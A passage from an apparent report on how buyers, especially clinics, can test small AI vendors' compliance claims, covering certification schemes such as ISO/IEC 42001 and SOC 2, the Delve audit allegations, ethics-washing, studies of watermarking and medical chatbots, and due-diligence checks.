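| Lawyer's rating, out of 100 answers | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
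|---|---|---|
| Full match with the expected answer | 71 | 70 |
| Strong legal alignment | 53 | 67 |
| Strong clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Strong governance advice | 84 | 76 |
| Low risk of unsupported claims | 61 | 78 |
| Strong overall | 59 | 75 |

TESSA had a clear lead in the AI-assisted scoring, but that lead almost disappeared when the lawyer did the scoring. The lawyer also found ordinary ChatGPT stronger on the law. This is a poor result for TESSA, because the comparison favoured it. The expected answers came partly from a guidebook by Sillberg and her colleagues that was among TESSA's documents. TESSA's answers were easier to read, so a small vendor might well trust them more.

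Most of the answers that lost marks were incomplete, and the lawyer judged only two of TESSA's answers to be wrong. An incomplete answer can still mislead a vendor if it omits a duty. Sillberg and colleagues also asked every question three times and found both systems very consistent, scoring about 0.97 out of 1. High consistency doesn't show that the answers are complete, because a system can omit the same duty each time.

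The 90% is also a score for the TESSA chatbot's answers to questions about the law. If the clinic vendor consulted TESSA and then advertised its assistant as "90% aligned with the AI Act", it would be presenting TESSA's score as a measure of its own product.

### Software that collects evidence from running systems

Other software takes its evidence from the product itself. Paul and Nandy propose 43 automatic tests that run before a release, at release and while the system is in use. One compares the current document collection with the version the firm last assessed and requires a new assessment if the two differ, which would catch a clinic's newly uploaded protocols. Another checks that the upstream provider's summary of training content exists and that software can read it, but a vague or inaccurate summary would still pass.

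Paul and Nandy compared these tests with a manual audit of two company systems by lawyers and engineers. For the advisory chatbot, the tests found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed and took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged, so most of the saving came from gathering evidence faster. For a system that writes marketing text, the tests found all four known problems, including missing machine-readable marks on the output.

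The marketing system also shows how much a pass depends on the choice of test. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. A vendor that tested only for openly harmful text could have reported an excellent result. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies only the criteria someone has encoded. Their software relies on the vendor having already chosen the right risk category, and it does not cover quality management, the conformity assessment procedure or registration.

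Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a commercial product from their own company, Algen.AI. Their example is an assistant that helps a lender decide on loans, and it works as follows:

1. The developer connects the software to the assistant with a few lines of code and declares the assistant high-risk.
2. The software blocks requests that try to manipulate the model, and replaces personal details such as email addresses with placeholders.
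3. It records which model answered, how long the answer took and how much text the model processed. It also stores hashes of the input and output.
4. A person reviews the records and enters an approval or rejection.
5. The software exports the records as a single file, labelled with the relevant articles of the AI Act and protected by another hash.

The file can show that the assistant called a certain model, that a filter ran and that someone using a reviewer's account approved the result, but not that the loan decision was fair or that the reviewer read the application. The risk category is whatever the developer typed in the first step. Naik and colleagues themselves say the software cannot provide legal conformity.

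If the clinic vendor keeps both the file and its hash, it can edit the file and calculate a new hash. If it sends each month's hash to the clinic, the clinic can detect later changes. Even then, the hashes won't reveal events that the software never recorded, perhaps because the vendor forgot to connect one of the assistant's functions.

Traccia deletes raw records after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan. The AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so a vendor should check that its plan keeps records for that long.

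### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Naik and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 offer no way to get technical evidence about a product. They sell an alternative, but their criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is largely fair.

ISO and IEC published the standard in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which here means a company's policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrections. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

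ISO doesn't issue certificates. The vendor pays a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents and then use interviews and a sample of records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one further audit each year.

Suppose the clinic vendor's procedure requires staff to ask the assistant 20 dosage questions before each release. The auditor finds 20 correct answers on file for every release sampled and raises no objection. The vendor has followed its procedure, but the assistant could still get about 14% of dosage questions wrong, because at 95% confidence, 20 correct answers rule out only error rates higher than that. A good auditor might ask why the vendor chose 20, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

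The certificate still suggests that somebody at the company is responsible for testing after an update and that the tests leave records. For a product that changes every few weeks, this may be more useful than one good test result from last year. The buyer should check the certificate's scope, which may include only one office or product line. If only the upstream model provider holds a certificate, it covers that provider's management and not the clinic vendor's.

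The certificate also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms. An "ISO 42001 certified" badge directly beside the assistant's name comes very close to suggesting this.

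### Who checks the certifier

A firm can generally sell ISO certificates without anyone's approval, but it can also seek accreditation from a national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in Britain. The body examines the firm's competence and independence, observes some of its audits and can suspend its accreditation. EU law allows each member state only one such body, which may not operate for profit.

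Certifiers that follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 must not provide consultancy on management systems or suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. These rules matter to small vendors, who often see preparation and audit advertised as one package.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies what auditors must know about AI, since an information security auditor may never have had to ask how a vendor retests its product after a model update. It also sets a minimum basis for calculating audit time, which makes it harder for certifiers to win customers by offering the shortest audit.

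A clinic can look up the certifier on the accreditation body's public list. It should check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since some certifiers are accredited only for other standards. Even then, the accreditation body reviews only a sample of the certifier's work.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

American customers often ask small software firms for a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification. A licensed accountant signs the report, which gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. A company can receive a clean report of either type even if its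 CV tool ranks women unfairly, because the examination is mainly about protecting data.

Sellers of compliance software emphasize this demand in their advertising. According to Constantin's *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* (2026), Scytale used billboards and a truck with an LED screen to tell founders at New York's Tech Week that their next customer would want SOC 2. These ads don't show how many sales startups lose without SOC 2, but they do show what startups are buying. Many want a SOC 2 report mainly because a customer has asked for it.

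Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sold software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and other security audits. Investors valued it at about $300 million. In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026) accused it of fraud in *Delve*, a long post on the newsletter site Substack. The pseudonymous author worked for a former Delve customer and wrote the post with people from other customers. They drew on their own experiences and on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

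The post contains these allegations:

- Delve's software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms approved them without real checks.
- A customer's public "trust page" listed security measures before the customer had done any work, and many of those measures never existed.
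- The reports were nearly identical. Development Corporate, a blog that summarised the allegations, gives the figure as 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports with the same standard text, which would be all but one.

DeepDelver is most reliable when describing the software from the customer's side. DeepDelver says that their own company publicly claimed to have done a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, when it had only run a vulnerability scan. DeepDelver also admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because correcting them would have taken a week. The allegation about the auditors depends more on inference from the leaked reports. Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, since honest audit firms also use templates. Identical test results, or conclusions written before the tests, would be much stronger evidence.

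Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not issue compliance reports. According to The American Bazaar, Delve also said that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent firms. In a later statement, Delve said that the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context, that every compliance platform uses policy templates, and that its critics had ignored more than 600 automated tests. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, quotes the founders as calling the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

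Delve and DeepDelver are partly arguing about different things. Auditors could sign the reports, as Delve says, even if Delve drafted the conclusions, as DeepDelver claims. The auditors' working papers could help settle the dispute because they should show who tested what, and when.

Delve offered its customers free repeat audits, free penetration tests and formal letters from auditors, which a company might do whether or not the allegations were true. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive confirmed the investor had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. One of Delve's founders described the split as "parting ways". Y Combinator's decision does not show whether the audit reports were sound.

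The Tech's article of 9 April 2026 reported allegations and denials but no finding by a court, an investigator or an accreditation body. No finding seems to have been published since, although an unannounced investigation could be under way.

The allegations still affected Delve's customers. Scape, a software company that had used Delve, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. That may be true, but a buyer who no longer trusts the audit has only the vendor's word for it. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that legal responsibility for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it.

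### Why weak firms may want easy certificates most

Even an honest certifier can end up with untrustworthy customers if its checks are light. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied this problem in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Adverse selection happens when an offer mainly attracts the people or firms that the other side least wants to deal with. Websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal indicating that they respected visitors' privacy. Edelman checked the seal's holders against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as junk email and unwanted software.

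By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference remained substantial when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it probably didn't arise just because sites with seals were larger commercial ones with more opportunity to misbehave. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that held it were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled the case.

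A purchased seal can be a sign of a careless vendor. Suppose 80 of 100 vendors are careful and 20 are careless. The careful ones already have satisfied customers, so only 20% of them pay for a seal, while 60% of the careless ones do. If everyone who pays receives the seal, 16 careful and 12 careless vendors hold it. About 43% of the holders are then careless, compared with 11% of the vendors without a seal.

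A certifier can prevent this by failing enough of the careless applicants. Let a be the share of each group that applies and p the share of those applicants that pass. Holding the seal is good news about a vendor only if

a(careless) × p(careless) < a(careful) × p(careful).

If all careful applicants pass, the right side is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The left side is 0.6 × p(careless), so p(careless) must be below one-third. The certifier must therefore fail more than two-thirds of careless applicants for its seal to be a good sign. If it fails 90% of them, about 7% of the holders are careless.

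SOC 2 reports differ from web seals because many large customers demand them from every supplier, so careful firms need one too. Adverse selection may instead happen when firms choose an auditor. A firm with poor security has the most to gain from an auditor that doesn't look closely, but a busy firm with good security may choose the same auditor because it is quick. DeepDelver describes something like the second motive. The author's company signed with Delve because it wanted to finish quickly, after negotiating the price down from $15,000 to $6,000 and being offered an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test as well. Nobody seems to have measured adverse selection among AI vendors, so the case for it rests on the similarity with web seals and on basic incentives.

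### What makes a certificate informative

A certificate is informative if a careless vendor would have had trouble getting it. The clinic can ask the certifier how many applicants failed, had to correct serious problems or later lost their certificates. If a certifier has never refused anyone, its checks are probably easy, though it may have unusually good clients. DeepDelver says that Delve reassured vendors by telling them it had never failed an audit. That claim should be a warning to anyone buying from those vendors.

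The clinic should also ask who gathered the evidence, who wrote the conclusions and who paid the auditor. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* advises companies to ask how an auditor forms its findings, because a sound firm tests controls and reviews evidence before it drafts conclusions. Boulay sells such audits and promotes its independence from compliance platforms, which it does not rely on for customers. Although this argument helps Boulay sell its services, an auditor that gets most of its work from one platform may hesitate to reject that platform's evidence because it could lose that work.

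The certificate should state what the auditor examined. "ISO/IEC 42001, development and support of the clinic assistant" is more useful than a logo because the clinic can compare it with the product it is buying. The certificate should also have a date and appear in a public register where the clinic can check whether the certifier has suspended or withdrawn it. For SOC 2, the clinic should ask for the full report, which is usually shared under a confidentiality agreement, and read the exceptions, where the accountant records controls that did not work as described.

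The clinic could not use any of these features to check whether the assistant gives the right dose. The clinic would need a certificate for the product, based on questions the vendor had not seen in advance. Such a certificate might record that an accredited laboratory tested version 3.2, running on a named model, with 300 representative dosage questions. It might also list the number of wrong answers and expire when the vendor changes the model.

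## Ethics-washing and the measured gap between claims and practice

A vendor without such a product certificate can still publish principles, badges and promises on its website. Ethics-washing means using ethical or compliance language to gain trust without the practices that the language implies. Critics first applied the term to governments and very large technology companies, so it needs some adjustment to fit a firm of eight people.

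### How the term developed

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, cites remarks by Chris Marsden at a Cambridge conference in May 2018 for the term "ethics-washing". Wagner complains that policy makers who could not or would not regulate technology were offering ethics as the easier option. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team told a panel that the company behaved ethically. She blamed the British government for the company having received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

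The philosopher Metzinger (2019) made a similar charge as a member of a European Commission expert group writing ethics guidelines for AI. Metzinger defined ethics-washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The group had 52 members, including 23 from companies and only four philosophers. By March 2019 its draft no longer contained any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that would always be off limits. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that companies have a commercial motive to prolong the debate, because this delays laws that could disrupt their business. In an opinion piece excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines deliberately vague but also the best in the world on the subject.

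Floridi, a member of the same group, was more hopeful in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). More than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in two years, so a company could pick whichever one matched what it already did. Floridi called this "ethics shopping" and thought that a single authoritative European text would make it easier to spot. Floridi called misleading claims and superficial measures "bluewashing" and proposed countering them with public evidence, education, metrics and eventually a certification system for digital products.

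Floridi's bluewashing describes a small vendor better than Metzinger's definition does. The EU has had an AI law since 2024, and a company of eight was never in a position to delay it. Wagner's worry still applies in a smaller way, because the vendor of the CV tool could answer a customer's question about the AI Act with a page about the OECD principles. Wagner suggested that anyone making ethical commitments should state how they relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict. Wagner's other minimum criteria were:

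- early and regular involvement of the people concerned;
- independent outside oversight;
- openness about why the organisation took its decisions;
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them;
- no use of ethics in place of fundamental rights.

Most of these don't need a large budget. The CV vendor could, for example, let a customer's staff representatives examine its bias tests.

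### A substitute for law, a misuse of ethics, or a signal

If ethics talk mainly replaces law, the obvious remedy is binding law. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks that some critics then go too far and dismiss moral philosophy along with corporate publicity, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". In a longer version for the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti argues that companies and these critics make the same mistake of treating ethics only as a means to some other end. Ethical reasoning loses its value to society as people pursue it more for reputation or profit.

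Bietti's argument also shows what a checklist can miss. A face recognition system may work equally well on everyone and still do harm because of where people use it. Similarly, the CV tool could pass every bias test while ranking applicants on things that have little to do with the job. A vendor that took ethics seriously would ask whether the ranking was a good idea before testing it for bias. But Bietti concludes that corporate ethics programmes are largely wrong.

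Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, focuses on who gets to define "ethics". In technology companies the word can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance, so a vendor and its customer may both call a product "ethical" and mean different things. Green also gives examples of principles that did not stop profitable work. For example, Microsoft published AI principles that included privacy, then invested in AnyVision, a facial recognition company that supported military surveillance in the West Bank.

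A buyer can't change the law or a vendor's motives, so it may be more useful to ask how hard a claim would be to fake. Economists call a claim that costs the speaker nothing "cheap talk". *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), which concerns environmental claims, draws on Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. On this theory, a signal is informative if it costs good firms less than bad ones, and costs bad firms so much that imitation doesn't pay. If B is the benefit of sending the signal, the condition is

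cost(careful) < B < cost(careless).

Suppose a vendor earns €10,000 a year from a contract with a clinic and offers to pay €5,000 for every wrong dose found in a yearly test of 300 new questions. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it can expect 0.3 errors a year, costing €1,500. If the rate is 2%, it can expect six errors, costing €30,000. Only the careful vendor gains by making this offer, but either could use the words "safe and responsible".

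The theory assumes that vendors know how good they are. A careless vendor may never have measured its error rate, so it might make the same offer in good faith and then be unable to pay.

An inexpensive signal can still be credible if it is hard to fake for some other reason. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) gives two examples from biology. A gazelle that jumps high in front of a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, because a slow gazelle can't do the same. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have those colours too. Similarly, a vendor can publish a policy page without following it. A live session in which nurses type their own questions is harder to fake, like the gazelle's jump, and takes an honest vendor about an hour.

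### Four ways a claim can come to be false

Metzinger's definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely see. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found 15 academic papers that defined ethics-washing, some by intentions, some by behaviour and some by both. They chose a behavioural definition, under which an organisation is ethics-washing if it signals a commitment to ethics and doesn't act in line with it. This suits a buyer, who can observe what a vendor does. But a vendor can meet this definition without meaning to deceive, and the right response depends on how the false claim came about.

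| Case | Example for the CV tool | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | The vendor advertises a bias test that it knows nobody ran | Invented results, or internal messages | Penalties, and an end to the contract |
| Careless copying | An employee pastes a competitor's paragraph on fairness into the website | The same wording elsewhere, and nobody at the company who can explain it | Deleting the paragraph, or doing what it promises |
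| Honest misreading of the law | The vendor thinks its tool is not high-risk because a recruiter makes the final choice | A written explanation that contains the mistake | Legal guidance and a corrected claim |
| A claim that was once true | The vendor tested for bias, but the upstream model has changed twice since then | A genuine report on an older version | A new test, and a date on the claim |

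The wrong remedy can make things worse. A heavy fine for an honest misreading may lead other vendors to publish less, and free legal guidance may only help a dishonest vendor choose more convincing words. A vendor can also be both careless and dishonest, like the former Delve customer that knowingly adopted inaccurate policies to save a week's work.

A buyer may be unable to tell these cases apart at first, but can learn more by pointing out the error and waiting. A vendor that copied a paragraph carelessly can remove it the same day, and one with an outdated test can give a date for the next one. If the claim is still on the website two months later, the vendor can no longer call it an innocent mistake.

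### Signs in a small vendor's material

The signs below are reasons to ask a question, not proof of washing. Some vendors have a good product and a bad website.

| Sign | Invented example | Observation that would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A framework without a version or article | "Built to EU AI Act standards" | The vendor can't name the articles that apply to its product |
| A principle with no control behind it | "Fairness is in our DNA" | The vendor has no test, no responsible person and no record of a decision that the principle changed |
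| A certificate whose scope leaves out the product | A badge on the CV tool's page from an audit of the sales office | The scope line on the certificate does not mention the tool |
| An upstream provider's credentials presented as the vendor's own | "Our AI is independently audited" | The audit report names the model company and not the vendor |
| An implied endorsement | The WHO emblem in a row of customers' logos | WHO confirms that it gave no permission, or the emblem merely links to a public document |

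A principle with no control to enforce it is probably the hardest of these to detect, because written policies are easy to produce. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics-washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. A binding constraint should occasionally change what a vendor releases or when, so the clinic could ask the vendor for an example of a release it delayed or a feature it dropped because of a principle on its website.

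Biddle and colleagues apply a similar idea to ethics offices, which they consider merely symbolic without power inside the organisation. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. The council would have met four times a year, without pay, and Google's development teams could have ignored its advice. A company of eight people is unlikely to have an ethics office, but someone there must decide when to release a new version, and a buyer can ask whether anyone else has the power to block the release.

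### Image generators and the marks they leave out

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) compared large and small developers on two practices that the AI Act would soon require: machine-readable marks that let software recognise AI-generated images, and visible labels on deep fakes, which are realistic but false images of people, places or events.

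The researchers chose 50 widely used systems, mostly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. Ten came from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They requested at least two images from each system: a neutral picture of a PhD student and a deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They also read the systems' documentation, inspected any public code and ran the images through tools that detect known marks.

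| Where the system's model comes from | Systems | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, marked in only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Another company's model, mostly through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| A model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| An undisclosed model under the seller's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) had a machine-readable mark. The share was 80% for companies that used their own model and about 28% for the rest. The 28% is too high for small vendors, because it includes products from Microsoft, Canva and the French model developer Mistral. Without those three, 8 of 37 systems (about 22%) had a mark.

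The study also shows that an upstream provider's good practice doesn't automatically carry over to a wrapper product. The model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include invisible watermarks with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find these watermarks in many of the systems built on the two companies' models. A vendor of such a system could truthfully advertise that its model came from a company that watermarks its images, even if the vendor's own images were unmarked.

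Visible labels were rarer. Only four systems (8%) labelled the deep fake automatically and permanently. Five more added a label that users could avoid by changing a setting or, with some small vendors, paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that few systems add labels because of their effect on customers, not because of cost or technical difficulty.

None of this breached the AI Act, because the transparency duties had not yet started. The researchers may also have missed marks that no public tool can detect, and they did not record whether the vendors claimed to follow the Act. Their study measures how far practice fell short of an upcoming legal duty, so vendors may have improved since. The last grace period for marking ended on 2 December 2026, so repeating the study now would test compliance with the marking rule.

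### Medical chatbots in a public store

*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) studies products that are closer to the clinic assistant. OpenAI's GPT Store lets people publish custom chatbots, called GPTs, which are very thin wrappers that add instructions and tools to OpenAI's own models. In January 2026 the researchers searched the store with 171 medical keywords, removed irrelevant results and kept 6,233 medical GPTs. They examined 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom.

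To look for misuse, they gave each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions to another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored them against OpenAI's usage policies. These policies prohibit scams and privacy violations, for example, and restrict medical advice. The result was above the researchers' threshold for misuse in 49.8% of cases. The most popular GPTs did worst:

- 54.3% of the top group were above the threshold.
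- 48.0% of the middle group were above it.
- 33.6% of the bottom group were above it.

The overall figure probably overstates the problem across the store, because the most popular GPTs made up two-thirds of the sample but only about a sixth of the 6,233. If the share among the unexamined GPTs is between the shares for the middle and bottom groups, the share for all 6,233 would be between 37% and 49%.

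The threshold is also debatable. Ogundoyin and colleagues set it with a clustering method that splits any set of scores into two groups, so some GPTs would have been placed in the worse group even if all of them had been fairly good. Human reviewers agreed with the automated result in about nine cases out of ten, but both assessments covered how developers presented their GPTs, not what the GPTs did in conversation.

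The results on privacy policies need less interpretation. Of the 6,233 GPTs, 170 could send information to outside services, and Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a privacy policy for only 73 of those. The other 97 (57%) either gave no link or gave one that did not lead to a policy, often because the link was broken or the service no longer existed. Seven GPTs linked to an unrelated policy. A link labelled "privacy policy" is a small compliance claim that anyone can check by opening it.

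The researchers also asked each GPT one exam-style medical question five times. Gemini again graded the answers, and about a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or less out of 1 for accuracy. One question can't establish a GPT's error rate, and five GPTs received zero for declining to give medical advice, though that may have been the most responsible answer. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or reviews, so a clinic can't judge a product's quality by its popularity.

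These findings concern OpenAI's rules, not the AI Act or WHO guidance. Many of the GPTs are probably hobby projects, since 3,346 of the 6,233 were their author's only GPT and most had fewer than 100 conversations. A company that sells to clinics has more to lose, so it might do better.

### Large companies and their White House commitments

Large companies also have trouble showing that they did what they promised. In 2023 and 2024, 16 of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments written by the White House, which covered matters such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

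The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that scored zero may still have had good security and not disclosed it, which is sometimes sensible.

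Vague wording made the scoring harder. One indicator, for example, was whether a company took steps to "protect children", which could mean many things. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team then settled the rest. The average score for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models passed automatically.

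The 53% is not a benchmark for small vendors, because these companies made different promises and employ staff to publish reports. But a missing document is probably weak evidence of ethics-washing, since even companies with such resources left much of their work undocumented.

### Whether aspirational claims lead firms to improve

A defender of loose claims could argue that even premature ones do some good. Employees and customers can hold a vendor to the high standards it announces, and the vendor may eventually meet them. If critics punish every gap between claims and practice, vendors may stop setting public goals.

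Wang and colleagues' scores give this some support. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. But the members include some of the biggest developers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores can't show what any company would have done without signing.

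Green's examples, by contrast, suggest that publishing principles may not change what a company does. Under pressure from employees, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage, and then published AI principles. Several years later, despite those principles, it was aggressively seeking new defence contracts. Green also cites older research on business ethics, which found that corporate codes do little to promote ethical behaviour.

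Governments may have reasons to tolerate vague principles. *Fugazi regulation for AI* presents an economic model in which a state that wants both innovation and less uncertainty can, under some conditions, justify rules that nobody enforces. The model explains why a government might accept ethics-washing, but it is not evidence that the firms improve.

The evidence doesn't settle whether aspirations help, but a vendor can get any benefits of a public goal without making a false statement. If the CV vendor says "We will publish a bias test by March 2027", customers can check in April whether it published one. Saying "We test for bias" before it has run a test would be false, and the case for aspirational claims doesn't justify that.

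Buyers are also partly responsible for ethics-washing. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. A clinic that accepts a badge because it makes the purchase easier helps make such badges worthwhile for vendors.

### A study that would test the claims directly

Wang and colleagues compared promises with published evidence, but only for large companies. The studies of image generators and medical chatbots included many small developers but did not start from what those developers said about the AI Act, the OECD principles or WHO guidance. All three also collected their data before August 2026, when the AI Act's transparency duties began. A direct study could work as follows:

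1. Draw 400 small vendors' products at random from software marketplaces and public purchasing records, without favouring popular ones. Choose 200 whose vendors claim to follow the AI Act and 200 similar products whose vendors make no such claim.
2. Save a dated copy of each website and record the exact wording.
3. Check the duties that an outsider can test, such as the notice that users are dealing with an AI and the machine-readable mark on generated content.
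4. Ask each vendor that makes a claim for the evidence behind it, and allow four weeks for a reply.
5. Have two people grade every product separately, without knowing which vendors made a claim.
6. Send each vendor its result and correct any mistakes before publication.
7. Repeat the checks six months later.

The most important comparison is with products without a claim. Suppose 60% of products with a claim show a proper AI notice, compared with 45% of products without a claim. Although 60% may seem low, the claim is still useful to a buyer because products with it are more likely to show the notice. With 200 products in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 25 percentage points. If both groups scored 60%, a buyer would have no reason to pay attention to the claim.

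Automating the grading could harm honest firms. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors make false claims, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 10% of the honest vendors. It would flag 18 vendors correctly and eight wrongly, so nearly a third of the flagged vendors would be honest. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), which presents a detector for exaggerated claims about AI, warns that a false accusation could badly damage a young company's chances of raising money. It recommends cautious thresholds for such firms and using the output only to decide which cases human experts should review first.

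Repeating the checks after six months would help separate outdated claims from claims that were never true, because some products would have changed in the meantime. It would also provide some evidence on whether firms grow into aspirational claims. That idea would be better supported than it is now if vendors that had added a claim since the first round improved more than similar vendors that had not.

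## Checks by buyers, with hospitals as the example

A clinic can carry out its own second-party assessment of a product it wants to buy, without needing a study of 400 products. As the customer, it has more reason than the vendor to look for faults, because it would have to deal with them after the purchase, and it can refuse to pay.

Several sets of rules apply when a hospital buys AI. WHO's principles set out general aims such as safety and accountability. Medical device law determines whether the software needs outside approval. The AI Act places duties on both the hospital and the vendor. Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For AI in medical devices, these duties start in August 2028.

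### What buyers can do and what it costs

| Check | What it can reveal | Rough estimate of the cost to a small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Missing documents, and answers that don't match the website | Half a day |
| Contract clauses | Whether the vendor will stand behind its claims | A few hours of a lawyer's time |
| Trial use | Mistakes on the clinic's own questions | Several days of doctors' and nurses' time |
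| Audit | Whether the vendor's records support its answers | Several thousand euros for an outside specialist |
| Continued monitoring | Problems that start after an update | A few hours a month for as long as the clinic uses the product |

A questionnaire takes buyers little work because they can copy an existing one. Essex LMC, a committee that represents family doctors in an English county, includes a letter with ten questions for vendors of AI scribes in its *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026). AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One question is whether the vendor's approvals from the National Health Service (NHS) cover every function, including summaries and clinical codes. The answer could reveal that a vendor has approval only for transcription. None of the ten questions is about how often the tool makes mistakes, but in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled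 ambient scribing products*, NHS England, which oversees the service, advises buyers to ask about rates of errors and omissions. Buyers of recruitment software could borrow from Punzi and colleagues' checklist, which turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into questions for vendors.

Contract clauses matter most after the sale. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) is a letter to hospital leaders that the head of the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, also signed. It says contracts should give hospitals the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. A clinic could ask for 30 days' notice of a new model version, the results of the vendor's regression test and the right to leave without a penalty if dosage errors increase. The vendor should promise no more notice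 than it gets from the company that supplies the model.

A trial produces some of the best evidence a buyer can get, because the vendor does not choose what is tested. NHS England limits trials of AI scribes to four months and requires vendors to meet its standards throughout. Once a product is in regular use, NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse performance data independently of the manufacturer.

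There seem to be no figures on how often small buyers use the stronger checks, but cost and staffing are clear obstacles. If a clinic pays €10,000 a year for an AI assistant, an audit could cost a large part of that, and a vendor of eight people could not host an audit by each of its customers. SSLMCs, a group of committees for family doctors, points out that every deployment of an AI scribe needs a clinical safety officer, a registered health professional trained in the safety of digital systems. The group calls it "unrealistic" for every practice to appoint its own. Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. The group wants regional NHS bodies to fund a doctor to do the job for many practices, but many of those bodies cannot yet give consistent advice.

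### When an assistant becomes a medical device

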